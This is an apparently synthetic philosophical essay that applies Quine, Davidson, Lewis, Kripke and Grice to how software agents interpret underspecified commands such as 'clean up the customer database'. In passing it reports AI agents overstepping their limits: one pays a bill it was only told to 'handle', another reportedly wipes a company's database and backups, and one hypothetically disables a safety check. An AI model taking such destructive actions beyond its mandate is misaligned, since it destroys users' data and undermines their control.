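# Indeterminacy of meaning and how agents should interpret underspecified commands

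## What an underspecified command leaves open

"Clean up the customer database" is an underspecified command. It leaves open what to do, to which records, how extensively, and for what purpose. People routinely give each other commands like this and mostly get what they wanted. Philosophers of language and lawyers have long argued over what determines the meaning of such a command. The question now matters in practice because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can carry out commands on real files and data.

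The person who gives the command is the speaker, and whoever has to carry it out is the agent. Suppose the agent is software that can read, change and delete records in the database. The database holds 10,000 records, of which 400 are exact duplicates of other records and another 1,500 belong to accounts inactive for two years. Dates appear in two styles and phone numbers in several. The command has at least three reasonable readings.

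| Reading | What the agent does | Records deleted | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Removes the duplicates | 400 | 9,600 |
| I | Removes the duplicates and the inactive accounts | 1,900 | 8,100 |
| F | Corrects the formatting and deletes nothing | 0 | 10,000 |

Each reading also requires the agent to leave everything else alone. If the speaker meant D and the agent carries out I, it removes every duplicate, as the speaker wanted, but also 1,500 records that the speaker wanted to keep.

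### Compliance conditions

A command is neither true nor false, but it has compliance conditions, the outcomes that would count as carrying it out. These parallel a statement's truth conditions, the situations in which it is true. If the 400 duplicates are gone and the other 9,600 records are unchanged, the command has been carried out under D but not under F.

Theorists of the imperative use closely related ideas. The linguist Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, takes the content of an imperative to be its "realization conditions". The philosopher Fine, in *Compliance and Command III*, identifies the content with the plans that comply with the imperative, where a plan specifies what to do in each of a range of circumstances. Fine imagines a robot that receives information in one set of sentences and instructions in another, and must work out what to do from both. The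 robot is meant to believe the information but follow the instructions, so it needs instructions that make clear how to follow them, which "Clean up the customer database" does not do.

Hardly any command is fully specified by its words alone. John Searle gives the example of a customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes, which Recanati (2002) discusses at length in *The Limits of Expressibility*. A steak that arrives at the customer's house encased in concrete does not satisfy the order, though the customer never mentioned concrete. Searle makes the same point with the verb "cut", which he holds to have a single meaning. Someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has disobeyed, and so has someone who is told to cut the cake and runs a lawnmower over it. Recanati adds that changing the background assumptions changes what counts as obeying. If a firm slices grass into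 strips and sells it as instant lawn, the knife may be the right tool. A speaker cannot remove the need for background assumptions by spelling them out, because they are endless and each new sentence rests on more of them.

The nineteenth-century jurist Francis Lieber had already made the same point about household orders. In his example, a housekeeper gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber lists eight things the servant must understand, including that the money is not a present, that the change comes back, and that the meat is for the family. He argues that if the housekeeper had said all eight aloud, each would have needed specifications of its own. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints the passage, and the American judge Richard Posner quoted it in a 2013 opinion.

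So writing clearer commands is good advice, but it has limits. The soupmeat order and the database order also have different problems. Eskridge (1995) observes in *Fetch Some Soupmeat* that the soupmeat order seems straightforward because the housekeeper and servant share the same assumptions and nothing on the errand upsets them. But an agent can share every ordinary assumption about databases (do not sell the records, do not wipe the whole table) and still face D, I and F.

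### Ambiguity, vagueness and indeterminacy

In everyday speech, people call almost any unclear command "ambiguous". Philosophers use the word more narrowly, which is useful because different kinds of unclarity need different remedies.

An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the noun "bat" as an example. Grammar can also create ambiguity. "Delete the duplicate accounts and invoices" can mean either to delete only the duplicates of both kinds or to delete the duplicate accounts and every invoice.

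According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, there is wide agreement that vagueness is a matter of borderline cases. The command "Delete the old accounts" has one meaning, but "old" has borderline cases. An account that nobody has touched for ten years is old and one from last week is not, but no rule of English determines whether an account untouched for twenty months is old.

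"Clean up" is somewhat vague, but it leaves the choice between D and F open because it is general. In this it is closer to "aunt", another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, which has one meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. An order for filet mignon likewise doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked. A diner who gets it raw will protest that the order didn't mean that, while a butcher's customer will be content. D, I and F are all ways of cleaning up, and an agent that removed the duplicates and then fixed the phone numbers would have cleaned up in a single sense of the phrase. It is often hard to tell whether a word is general or ambiguous, but the distinction matters little for an agent with write access, since it has to do something definite either way.

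Underspecification is the broadest of these notions. A command's words can leave the action, the object, the limits or the purpose open because they are ambiguous, vague or general. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) counts a request as underspecified only when the request and the available context together fail to determine one course of action. By this definition, the same words can be underspecified in one office and clear in another. If the agent has read a written company procedure that defines a clean-up as removing only exact duplicates, D is the only reading left.

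Two further terms concern the facts about what the speaker meant. Suppose the speaker clearly intends D, and said so last week in an email the agent cannot open. Everything the agent can see fits D, I and F equally well. This is underdetermination, where one reading is right but the available evidence does not show which. More evidence would help, and asking the speaker would probably settle which reading is right.

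Now suppose the speaker glanced at the database, thought it was a mess, and never considered the inactive accounts. There may then be no fact that makes D right and I wrong. If so, the command's meaning is indeterminate, and more evidence about what the speaker meant cannot settle it. The agent can still ask, but a speaker who answers "just the duplicates" is making a decision on the spot rather than reporting an earlier one.

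Jeffrey King gives an example with the same structure, which Buchanan (2024) discusses in a review of King's book *Felicitous Underspecification*. A person on a beach watches some surfers in the distance and says to a friend, "Those guys are good." The speaker's intention excludes most groups of people but does not select one of the several overlapping groups of surfers that would fit. The friend still understands the remark perfectly well.

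Specialists have disagreed about this distinction. W. V. O. Quine argued that there is no fact of the matter about which translation of a sentence is correct. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, and that translation is no worse off than physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy. An agent can miss it too, because the command and the database look the same to it whether the speaker wrote that email or never thought about the inactive accounts.

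### Action, object, limits and purpose

It is possible to pin down three of these four and leave the fourth open.

"Deal with the 400 exact duplicates, and touch nothing else; we keep mailing people twice" leaves only the action open. The agent could delete the copies, merge them with their originals or mark them so that the mailing program skips them. "Delete last month's backup of the customer table, and only that, to free some disk space" leaves the object open if there were three backups last month. "Delete the 400 exact duplicates so that we stop mailing people twice" leaves the limits open, such as whether the agent may switch off a safety check that blocks the deletion or take the shop offline for an hour while it works.

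A command's purpose is the easiest omission to overlook, because the command can seem complete without it. Suppose an agent is told to "delete the 400 exact duplicates and change nothing else" and finds that thirty of the duplicates have orders attached in another table. Whether it should delete those thirty depends on what the deletion was for, which nothing in the command indicates.

Researchers who test agents rely on this independence. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from a US government standard for deciding who may do what on a computer system, which requires a person, an action, an object and an environment. The paper uses 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, or 2,208 instructions. The versions combine four degrees of clarity about the action, four about the object ("the old one" is near the unclear end) and two settings for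 how far a mistake would spread. The tools, starting state and correct action stay the same throughout, so any change in an agent's behaviour comes from the wording.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, divide what a command can leave open into goal, context and constraints. *LHAW* (2026), a set of tests built on long office-style tasks, derives a similar list from agents' failures on 33 tasks. It sorts the information the agents lacked into four categories: goal, constraint, input and context. The boundaries differ from list to list, which suggests that nobody should treat any one of them as the natural division. The speaker's purpose, or reason for giving the command, gets the least attention. Huang and colleagues define the goal as the intended final state and whatever the agent has to deliver, and an agent can know both without knowing why anyone wants them.

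Huang and colleagues also distinguish unclear information from missing information, and the difference is serious when the information is a limit on what the agent may do. In the unclear version of one scheduling task, the request forbids using clearly secret material but describes the tools that open personal profiles as resources for the job. A careful reader can see that there is something to ask about. In the other version, the request omits the prohibition, so nothing in it shows that a limit exists.

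Filling one of the four gaps does not logically fill another, but it can be evidence about how to fill another. For example, if a speaker has been complaining that customers get the same catalogue twice, D becomes a much better guess than F, even though the speaker has not said which records to delete.

### Agents that act on a reading

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it needs a harness, the software around the model, to act on a database. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the parts of a harness as a loop, tools, management of what the model sees, and guardrails. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses "harness" for the agent software in Codex, the company's coding tool.

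The harness sends the model the command, a list of the available tools and any background the developers chose to include. The model proposes a step, such as a query that counts duplicate records. The harness runs the query and returns the count, 400. The model proposes the next step, which might be a deletion. Depending on its settings, the harness either runs the deletion at once or waits for the speaker's approval. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

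The model chooses how to interpret a command, but the harness controls how much evidence the model has and whether it can ask the speaker a question, so a misreading is hard to blame on the model alone. For example, a model cannot follow a company's written procedure if the harness never provides it.

She and colleagues separate two ways in which an agent can go wrong. In one example, a user tells an agent to request $30 from someone, and the agent sends that person $30, which no reading of the words allows. In another, the user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays an overdue bill. Handling a request could mean paying it, rejecting it or asking the user about it, so the agent understood the English but chose one of several open readings without justification. Carrying out I when the speaker meant D is a fault of this second kind. It is harder to catch because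 the duplicates are gone and the agent can truthfully report that the database is cleaner. Huang and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agent did the task and whether it kept within the constraints, and count a run as successful only if it passes both.

A wrong reading does more harm when the agent acts on it than when it only answers a question. If the speaker asks how one might clean up the database and the model describes I, the speaker reads the answer, rejects it, and has lost a minute. If the agent carries out I, the 1,500 accounts are gone before the speaker has read anything. Recovering them requires a backup that the agent did not also delete. Ji and colleagues cite a company that reportedly lost both its live database and the backups to an agent in 2026. Later steps add to the damage because the agent bases each one on its initial reading.

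Philosophers, engineers and lawyers who write about such commands address two questions. The first is what, if anything, makes one of D, I and F the right reading. The second is what an agent should do when it does not know which reading is right. Answering the first does not necessarily answer the second. An agent might be certain that the speaker's intention determines the right reading but have no way to find out what the speaker intended. Another agent, with no view about meaning, could still ask the speaker before deleting anything.

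## Quine's indeterminacy of translation and whether it affects obedience

The most radical answer to what makes D, I or F the right reading of "Clean up the customer database" is that nothing does, because no sentence has a uniquely correct interpretation. Quine defended a view close to this from *Word and Object* (1960) onwards. If no fact settles what a speaker's words require, an agent can hardly do what they require. But one of Quine's two arguments leaves the compliance conditions of every command unchanged, and the other has little bearing on commands to delete things. A later puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke is more troublesome for obedience.

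### Radical translation

Quine imagines a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language and has no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess and tests it. After working out which words seem to signal yes and no, the translator points at another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", then does the same with an owl. The speaker assents to the rabbit and dissents from the owl. In Quine's terminology, "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, because the same sensory stimulations prompt people to assent to both.

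Translating a stranger's "gavagai" as "Lo, a rabbit" does not establish that the word refers to rabbits. A second translator might write "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is a part still attached to it, so every yes and no from the stranger that supports the first translation supports the second equally well. The same is true of "Lo, a rabbit time-slice", meaning a momentary stage in a rabbit's life. The three translations disagree about what the stranger is talking about, and no amount of pointing at rabbits will distinguish them. This is Quine's "argument from below" for the inscrutability of reference.

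One objection to Quine is that the translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine replied that the translator has only assumed that the local expression used in the question means "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", the answer could be yes even if gavagai refers to rabbit parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to repair the objection, while Christopher Hookway argued that a translator can always compensate for one odd choice with another elsewhere.

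So far the argument concerns only evidence. To get from "the evidence does not decide" to "there is no fact", Quine needs a premise about which facts exist, and his naturalism supplies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains that he held that science is the place to find out what is real, and that philosophers have no separate standpoint from which to add to its findings. For language, this means that either physical facts determine the facts about meaning or there are no facts about meaning. Quine took the relevant physical facts to be people's dispositions to verbal behaviour. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage in which he allows two expressions to be determinately alike in meaning only so far as speech dispositions settle the matter. If every disposition fits both rabbits and rabbit parts, no further fact makes one translation right.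 Anyone who thinks that a speaker's intentions are further facts, and that they fix meaning, can reject the argument at this step.

### The argument from above

Critics spent so much effort on the rabbit that Quine came to prefer a different argument, which starts from scientific theories.

Scientists test sentences against observation in groups rather than one at a time. When a prediction fails, they can keep a favourite hypothesis by giving up something else, such as the assumption that the instrument worked. So different total theories of the world can fit all possible evidence. But people always work from within some theory, and the theory they accept settles what they count as fact, so Quine did not conclude that there are no facts about the world.

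Suppose two translators both accept theory A and translate all the stranger's observation sentences in the same way, by matching stimulus meanings. The first credits the stranger with believing theory A, and the second with believing theory B, a more peculiar theory with the same observable consequences. Nothing the stranger is disposed to say favours either translator. Since both accept A, they agree on all the physical facts, but those facts don't determine which translation is right. By the naturalist premise, no other fact does either. The translators disagree about whole sentences, so the same remark by the stranger might be true on one translation and false on the other.

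Chomsky's comparison of translation with physics is an objection to the last step. Quine's full reply is that translation is underdetermined twice, since translators can still diverge after the choice of a physical theory has settled the physical facts. But this reply only works for someone who already agrees that behaviour exhausts the facts about meaning. Chomsky can treat what a speaker means as something else for science to theorise about, like neutrinos. Robert Kirk pressed a similar point as a dilemma. If Quine assumes that matching stimulus meanings is enough for correct translation, the argument from above presupposes what the argument from below was meant to show. If he does not, his conclusion does not follow.

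Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object that Quine's reasoning applies to our own language as well as to unfamiliar ones, so it implies that a speaker who says "Delete the duplicates" does not determinately mean duplicates. Yet people ordinarily take themselves to know what they mean without studying their own behaviour. The objection matters for agents because an agent that asks a speaker "What did you mean?" assumes that the speaker has an answer to report.

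Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, held that nobody had given a good argument for or against the thesis. He thought that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the actual degree is probably not very high. His criticism of the case for the thesis seems fair when applied to the argument from above, which depends on the existence of theories like B but doesn't produce one.

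### Charity and Lewis's constraints

Quine accepted that people translate successfully. His translator chooses "rabbit" over "rabbit part" out of a kind of empathy, because that choice makes conversation go smoothly. Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, developed this idea much further.

Davidson's interpreter wants a theory that gives the truth conditions of every sentence in a stranger's language, for example that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The evidence is which sentences the stranger holds true, and when. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. The interpreter could work out either the meanings or the beliefs from the other, but starts out knowing neither. Davidson therefore relies on the principle of charity, which is the assumption that the stranger is rational and has beliefs broadly like the interpreter's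 own. If the stranger says "Es regnet" in the rain, the interpreter supposes that the stranger believes it is raining. Because the aim is to make the stranger intelligible, the interpreter sometimes has to attribute a mistaken belief.

The principle of charity sometimes leaves more than one interpretation open. Davidson considers someone who often applies "blue" to things that other people call green, such as emeralds. An interpreter can say that this person means green by "blue" and has true beliefs about emeralds, or that the person means blue and has false beliefs about them. Davidson held that no fact about the world settles which is right, as long as the interpreter uses one consistently. He did not think this made meaning unreal, just as temperature is real even though Fahrenheit and centigrade give different numbers for it.

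Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and centigrade is less comforting for commands, because a change of interpretation, unlike a change of temperature scale, can alter what the agent should do. Suppose an office manager usually calls accounts "inactive" when the customer has stopped paying, even if the customer logs in every day. The manager says "Delete the inactive accounts." If the manager uses "inactive" to mean unpaid, the agent complies by deleting the unpaid accounts. If the manager uses it to mean idle, and wrongly believes that non-payers have stopped logging in, the agent complies by deleting the idle accounts and must keep the accounts of non-payers who still log in. In practice, Davidson's claim that nothing decides between the two interpretations looks too quick here, because the agent can show the manager the login history of a non-payer who still logs in. If the manager replies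 "Oh, I thought they'd all left", that is good evidence of a mistaken belief.

David Lewis thought interpretation needs more constraints than Davidson used. In his thought experiment, an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six constraints.

| Constraint | What the interpretation must do |
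|---|---|
| Charity | Credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires he ought to have in his circumstances |
| Rationalization | Give Karl good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Treat Karl as willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true |
| Generativity | Derive Karl's meanings simply and uniformly from a finite set of rules |
| Manifestation | Make Karl's beliefs and desires show up in his behaviour |
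| Triangle | Keep what Karl means the same, whichever language the interpreter states it in |

For commands, the useful change is that the interpreter considers desires from the start. Davidson's evidence is about sentences that people hold true, and someone who gives an order does not thereby hold anything true. Truthfulness does not help directly either, since an order is not an assertion. Charity and rationalization still apply, and both count against an interpretation on which the speaker wants to lose 1,500 paying customers for no reason.

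Lewis accepted that some mild indeterminacy of the "gavagai" sort might remain under all six constraints. He denied that two interpretations could meet them perfectly and still attribute radically different beliefs and desires to Karl. If somebody produced such a pair, Lewis said, it would show that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

Hilary Putnam later argued that adding constraints only adds more words that need interpreting. Lewis answered that some properties are more natural than others and therefore make better candidates for reference. Being green is more natural than being "grue", which means green until some date and blue afterwards, and a rabbit is a better candidate than an undetached rabbit part. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, defends this answer against the charge that it is ad hoc, but finds severe limitations in it. Simplicity alone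 cannot pick out the sensible interpretation. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, points out that an interpreter with a sufficiently odd vocabulary can state an odd interpretation just as briefly as other people state the sensible one.

### When every name refers to the next record

Quine's later argument for the inscrutability of reference doesn't rely on the rabbit example, and it is easy to apply to a database. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) describes it as a two-step procedure. The interpreter first chooses a proxy function, a rule that pairs each object with exactly one proxy that no other object shares. Pairing rabbits with their parts fails this test, since one rabbit has many parts. The interpreter then takes every name to refer to the proxy of its usual referent, and every predicate to apply to the proxies of the things it usually applies to.

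We can number the 10,000 customer records r1 to r10,000, in the order they had when the speaker gave the command. We define the proxy of each record as the next one, and the proxy of r10,000 as r1. Everything outside the database is its own proxy.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Record 17" | r17 | r18 |
| "x is a duplicate" | x is a duplicate | the record before x is a duplicate |
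| "Delete x" | remove x | remove the record before x |

On the ordinary interpretation, "Record 17 is a duplicate" is true if r17 is a duplicate. On the shifted interpretation, "Record 17" refers to r18, and "is a duplicate" applies to r18 if the record before it is a duplicate. The record before r18 is r17, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances on both interpretations.

The command "Delete record 17" works the same way. Under the shifted interpretation, "record 17" refers to r18 and "delete" means removing the record before the one referred to, so the agent still removes r17.

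General commands also require the same actions under the shifted interpretation. "Delete every duplicate" ordinarily requires that, for every record x, if x is a duplicate, the agent removes x. The shifted version requires that, for every record x, if the record before x is a duplicate, the agent removes the record before x. Because the records are arranged in a circle, each one is the record before some x, so both versions require the agent to remove the same 400 records and keep the other 9,600.

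Williams observes that truth conditions plausibly help to explain how people respond to commands such as "shut the door", as well as to statements. An agent complies with "Delete record 17" exactly when the statement that it deletes record 17 is true, and the shift doesn't change when that statement is true. No one could tell from a log file, a backup or the speaker's complaints which interpretation the agent was using. So even if no fact makes "record 17" refer to r17 rather than r18, there is still a fact about whether the agent obeyed.

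The changes have to stay together. An agent that shifts the names but keeps the ordinary meaning of "delete" will make an off-by-one error and remove r18, which nobody asked for. This illustrates Bostrom's point that each of Quine's rival translations works alone, but people cannot switch back and forth between them.

The argument assumes that the shift preserves truth conditions. Nimtz notes that Quine's simplest version preserves only truth values, meaning which sentences are in fact true. That would be too little for a command, which concerns an outcome that does not exist yet, so the shift has to preserve truth values in every state the database might be in. This creates a small puzzle once the agent has deleted r18, because "Record 17" then refers to a record that no longer exists. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, discusses a similar worry raised by Vann McGee and finds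 it manageable, since people refer to Beethoven without difficulty although he no longer exists.

Getting from "the shifted interpretation works" to "reference is inscrutable" requires the stronger assumption that the only test of an interpretation is whether it gets whole sentences right. Nimtz rejects this assumption by Quine's and Davidson's own standards, because much speech responds to one part of a scene. A clerk who looks at r17 on the screen and says "That one's a duplicate" is reacting to r17, not r18. Nimtz would therefore reject the shifted interpretation, along with most of the proxy functions in the literature. In his view, the remaining choice is at worst between tigers and the surfaces or textures of tigers. This is a good objection to inscrutability, but it makes no difference to the agent, which should remove r17 if Nimtz is right and was going to remove it anyway.

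Williams raises a different problem. If an interpretation only has to get the truth conditions of whole sentences right, an interpreter can use one reference scheme now and another a moment later, so no fact makes a name keep its reference through an argument. An agent that reasons "Record 17 is a duplicate; every duplicate must go; so record 17 must go" needs "record 17" to stand for the same thing throughout. Williams concludes that radically inscrutable reference is unacceptable because it breaks the link between valid forms of argument and good reasoning. The agent's behaviour again stays the same, since each sentence keeps its usual truth conditions at every moment.

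The proxy function does not answer the argument from above, in which the rival translations differ over whole sentences. If Quine's argument gave "Clean up the customer database" two sets of compliance conditions, it would pose a problem for obedience. But rival translations have to agree with all of the speaker's dispositions, including dispositions to react to results. If a speaker would protest on finding the inactive accounts gone, that counts against I. Quine's examples of divergence are sentences far from observation, such as those about neutrinos, and whether an account still exists is easy to observe. So even by Quine's strict standard, the choice between D and I usually has an answer, except when speakers have not decided what they want and have no settled reaction.

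### Plus, quus and the fifty-first account

Kripke published his puzzle in 1982, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57, and they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different operation, quus, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum they had done before fits quus as well as plus, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer.

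According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants perfect access to every fact about the person's past behaviour and mind, and asks which of them singles out plus. Citing a general rule that the person learned doesn't help, because the sceptic can give the words of that rule a deviant reading as well. The person's disposition to answer 125 looks more promising, but their dispositions are also finite, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only at numbers too large for the person to handle. A disposition also seems to be a fact about what someone would say, not what they ought to say. *The Rule-Following Considerations* says that meaning plus brings with it countless truths about how one ought to use the sign.

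Unlike the shifted database, the quus hypothesis involves no compensating change elsewhere. Plus and quus give different answers to the next question.

Suppose an agent has deleted fifty "stale" accounts for a speaker, who was content each time. All fifty had been inactive for two years, and none was under legal hold, an instruction to preserve records because of a lawsuit or investigation. The speaker again says "Delete the stale accounts," but the next account, also inactive for two years, is under legal hold. The agent should delete it if "stale" means inactive for two years, but not if "stale" means inactive for two years and not under legal hold. The fifty past deletions support both definitions equally, as would five thousand if none of those accounts had been under hold.

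In most offices this is underdetermination, not indeterminacy. Kripke's sceptic grants us all the facts and argues that they still don't settle the meaning, whereas the agent has very few of the facts. The company may have a written policy on legal holds, or the speaker may have kept accounts like this one off the list on purpose, which the agent could find out by asking. Kripke's sceptic could object that the speaker's answer is just more words, which can also be read in deviant ways, and it is true that no answer will cover every account that might turn up. But the agent only needs to know what to do with this account, and an answer like "No, leave that" is enough for that.

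The case is harder if nobody had thought about legal holds when the office started calling accounts stale. Past use then doesn't settle whether the word covers accounts under a legal hold, and the speaker's own history may not either. Kripke's complaint about dispositions has some force against the proposal that the right rule is whatever the speaker would have said if asked. A manager in a hurry might well have said "Yes, all of them", but that wouldn't show that "stale" covered evidence in a lawsuit.

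The usual tie-breakers also work differently here than in arithmetic. Plus is simpler than quus, so anyone who thinks simplicity matters can choose plus on that basis. But "inactive for two years" is simpler than the same rule with an exemption, so an agent that prefers simple rules would delete the account under legal hold. Lewis's principle of charity supports keeping the account, because it requires interpreters to attribute to the speaker the desires a person in that position ought to have, which presumably include not destroying evidence. Two of Lewis's six constraints therefore conflict in this case, generativity (which favors simple rules) and charity, and following charity leads to the better decision.

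The example of the legal-hold exemption should worry people who deploy agents more than quus does, because such exemptions are ordinary, whereas Kripke calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild". Bostrom classes quus as fine-grained indeterminacy, unlike the large-scale kind that interested Quine, but a fine-grained difference is enough to matter to the owner of the fifty-first account.

### Uses of these arguments in writing on AI

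Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. They argue that training data are a finite history of use, so success on tests that resemble the training data does not show that a model has acquired a rule. In their addition example, models scored almost perfectly on sums up to the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The paper also examines six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse.

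This is useful evidence about how models extend a pattern, but it bears less on Kripke's own question, because anyone who marks the long sums as wrong is already assuming that "plus" means plus. Barman and colleagues are more interesting on Kripke's positive answer, that a community's practice of correction makes one continuation right. They point out that a model in a test faces only a fixed set of past judgements, while human speakers live among people who keep correcting them. A working agent can be closer to the human speaker's position than to the test, provided its harness shows the list of accounts to the person who gave the command before the deletion.

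In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use "gavagai" more broadly, to argue that AI systems must share human concepts before it makes sense to ask whether they share human values. For example, a young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one will find it hard to agree with an adult about a fair share. Their examples from AI include an image classifier that learned to associate "wolf" with snow in the background, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. They say the car had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They conclude that a system's use of the same English words as people does not show that it understands them in the same way.

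The conclusion is sensible, but Quine's argument gives it little support. Showing a wolf on grass to a classifier that labels snow as "wolf" will reveal the error. No test can separate Quine's rival translations, because they agree on every possible case. Testing can therefore find the dangerous mismatches, and those it can't find are harmless in the same way as the shifted database. Rane and colleagues also want the standard for mutual understanding to include shared conceptual structure as well as shared use of language. Quine would deny that there is any fact about such structure beyond what use reveals, so his view is hard to use in support of that standard. Their practical recommendation, that people and AI systems should refine their shared concepts through continued interaction, does not depend on his argument.

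Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider the stranger possibility that an AI system might sort the world into categories for which people have no words. In their example, a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records for the cause of falling lifespans finds a factor that is neither a disease nor anything else with a name. They argue that radical translation could then fail outright. Translators might find no matching human category, or they might be unable to begin, since the method relies on attributing beliefs and desires that the system might not have.

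Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping with alien content. Bridging means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one without being the same, much as "I am in pain" corresponds to "ouch". Integration means adopting the system's category and giving it a name. Cappelen and Dever focus mainly on what a system's outputs mean, so their argument bears more on an agent's reports than on the orders it receives. When an agent reports that it has removed "low-value" accounts, the phrase may not have its usual English meaning, but the person who gave the order can still read the list of accounts to see which ones were removed.

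A 2026 conference paper, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies indeterminacy to the agent's own attitudes. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed "thought logging", which would turn a system's internal processes into a running record of its beliefs, desires and other attitudes. The paper objects that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit an agent's behaviour and internal organisation equally well, so a thought log would partly reflect its author's interpretive choices. Suppose an agent has carried out I. One log records a belief that the speaker wanted the inactive accounts gone. Another records a desire for a smaller database and little concern for what the speaker wanted. Which log is right matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust the agent again. The paper recognises that its objection assumes attitudes are whatever the best interpretation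 attributes to the agent. It suggests answering the objection either by rejecting that assumption or by finding constraints strict enough to rule out all but one interpretation.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) draws a more pessimistic lesson from Quine and Wittgenstein. It argues that since no rule tells anyone how to apply a rule, the search for the reason an AI system calls one thing a cat and another a dog seems doomed. That conclusion is too strong for the case of stale accounts. An agent can cite the last login date and the absence of a legal hold, and a speaker can check both. Such explanations eventually run out, as they do between people, but usually well after the speaker has learned what went wrong.

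### Whether an agent should care

The case against practical relevance is strong, and Quine supplies part of it. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* quotes a passage in which he describes the point of radical translation as philosophical, a criticism of the uncritical notion of meanings, so he was not warning travellers about a practical problem. The effects of inscrutable reference cancel out before the agent changes anything on the disk, and the argument from above mostly concerns sentences that nobody issues as orders. An agent that stopped work because "record 17" might refer to r18 would be useless, and asking the speaker would not help, because the answer would be inscrutable in the same way.

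Speakers and agents both tend to treat a long run of successful commands as proof that they mean the same thing by a word. Kripke's puzzle shows that a long run is weak evidence when all the cases in it are alike. Fifty uneventful deletions of "stale" accounts provide almost no evidence about whether the word covers accounts under legal hold. Before deleting the fifty-first, an agent should check whether any of the fifty was under hold and, if none was, treat the meaning of "stale" as unsettled.

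## Grice: the command means what the speaker intended

The philosopher Paul Grice began his account of meaning with speakers' intentions, whereas Quine considered only people's dispositions to behave. On Grice's view, "Clean up the customer database" requires D if the speaker intended the agent to remove the duplicates and nothing else. This is close to what people have in mind when they complain, "That's not what I meant."

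### Speaker meaning

Meaning something takes more than wanting to affect somebody. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) imagines wanting to get a greedy man out of his room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, the man will run after it whether or not he sees why it was thrown, but Grice has not told him to leave. If Grice points to the door, the gesture works only if the man recognises what Grice wants. Similarly, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way even if the driver doesn't recognise what he wants, but waving works only if the driver does.

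For Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. He first took the intended effect of a command to be the action itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he changed this in 1968 to the hearer's intention to act, which the speaker wants to produce partly because the speaker wants the action done. So an agent that sets out to delete the 400 duplicates and finds the database locked has understood the command, though it has not carried it out.

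Only the speaker's primary intention counts towards the meaning. Suppose the speaker tells an agent to delete the duplicates so that customers stop getting two catalogues. The speaker means that the agent should delete the duplicates, and stopping the second catalogue is only the reason for the command. An agent that cancels the mailing instead disobeys the command, even though it achieves the purpose. The purpose is still good evidence of what the speaker means. In Grice's example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

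### The maxims, restated for commands

Hearers infer a speaker's intentions from their words largely by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, states this assumption as the cooperative principle: people should contribute what the accepted purpose of their conversation requires at each stage. He adds more specific maxims in four categories. Speakers should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more so (Quantity). They should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for (Quality). They should also be relevant (Relation) and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

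Grice worded his maxims for exchanging information and said they needed generalising to cover directing other people's actions. He did not generalise them in detail, but he described how each category applies to practical help. The table restates the maxims for a speaker giving a command and uses Grice's examples of help for the agent's side.

| Category | The speaker, in giving the command | The agent, in carrying it out |
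|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Mentions each requirement that the agent would not otherwise assume | Does as much as the job needs: a mechanic who needs four screws does not want two or six |
| Quality | Orders only what they want done and think possible | Delivers the real thing: a cook who needs sugar does not want salt |
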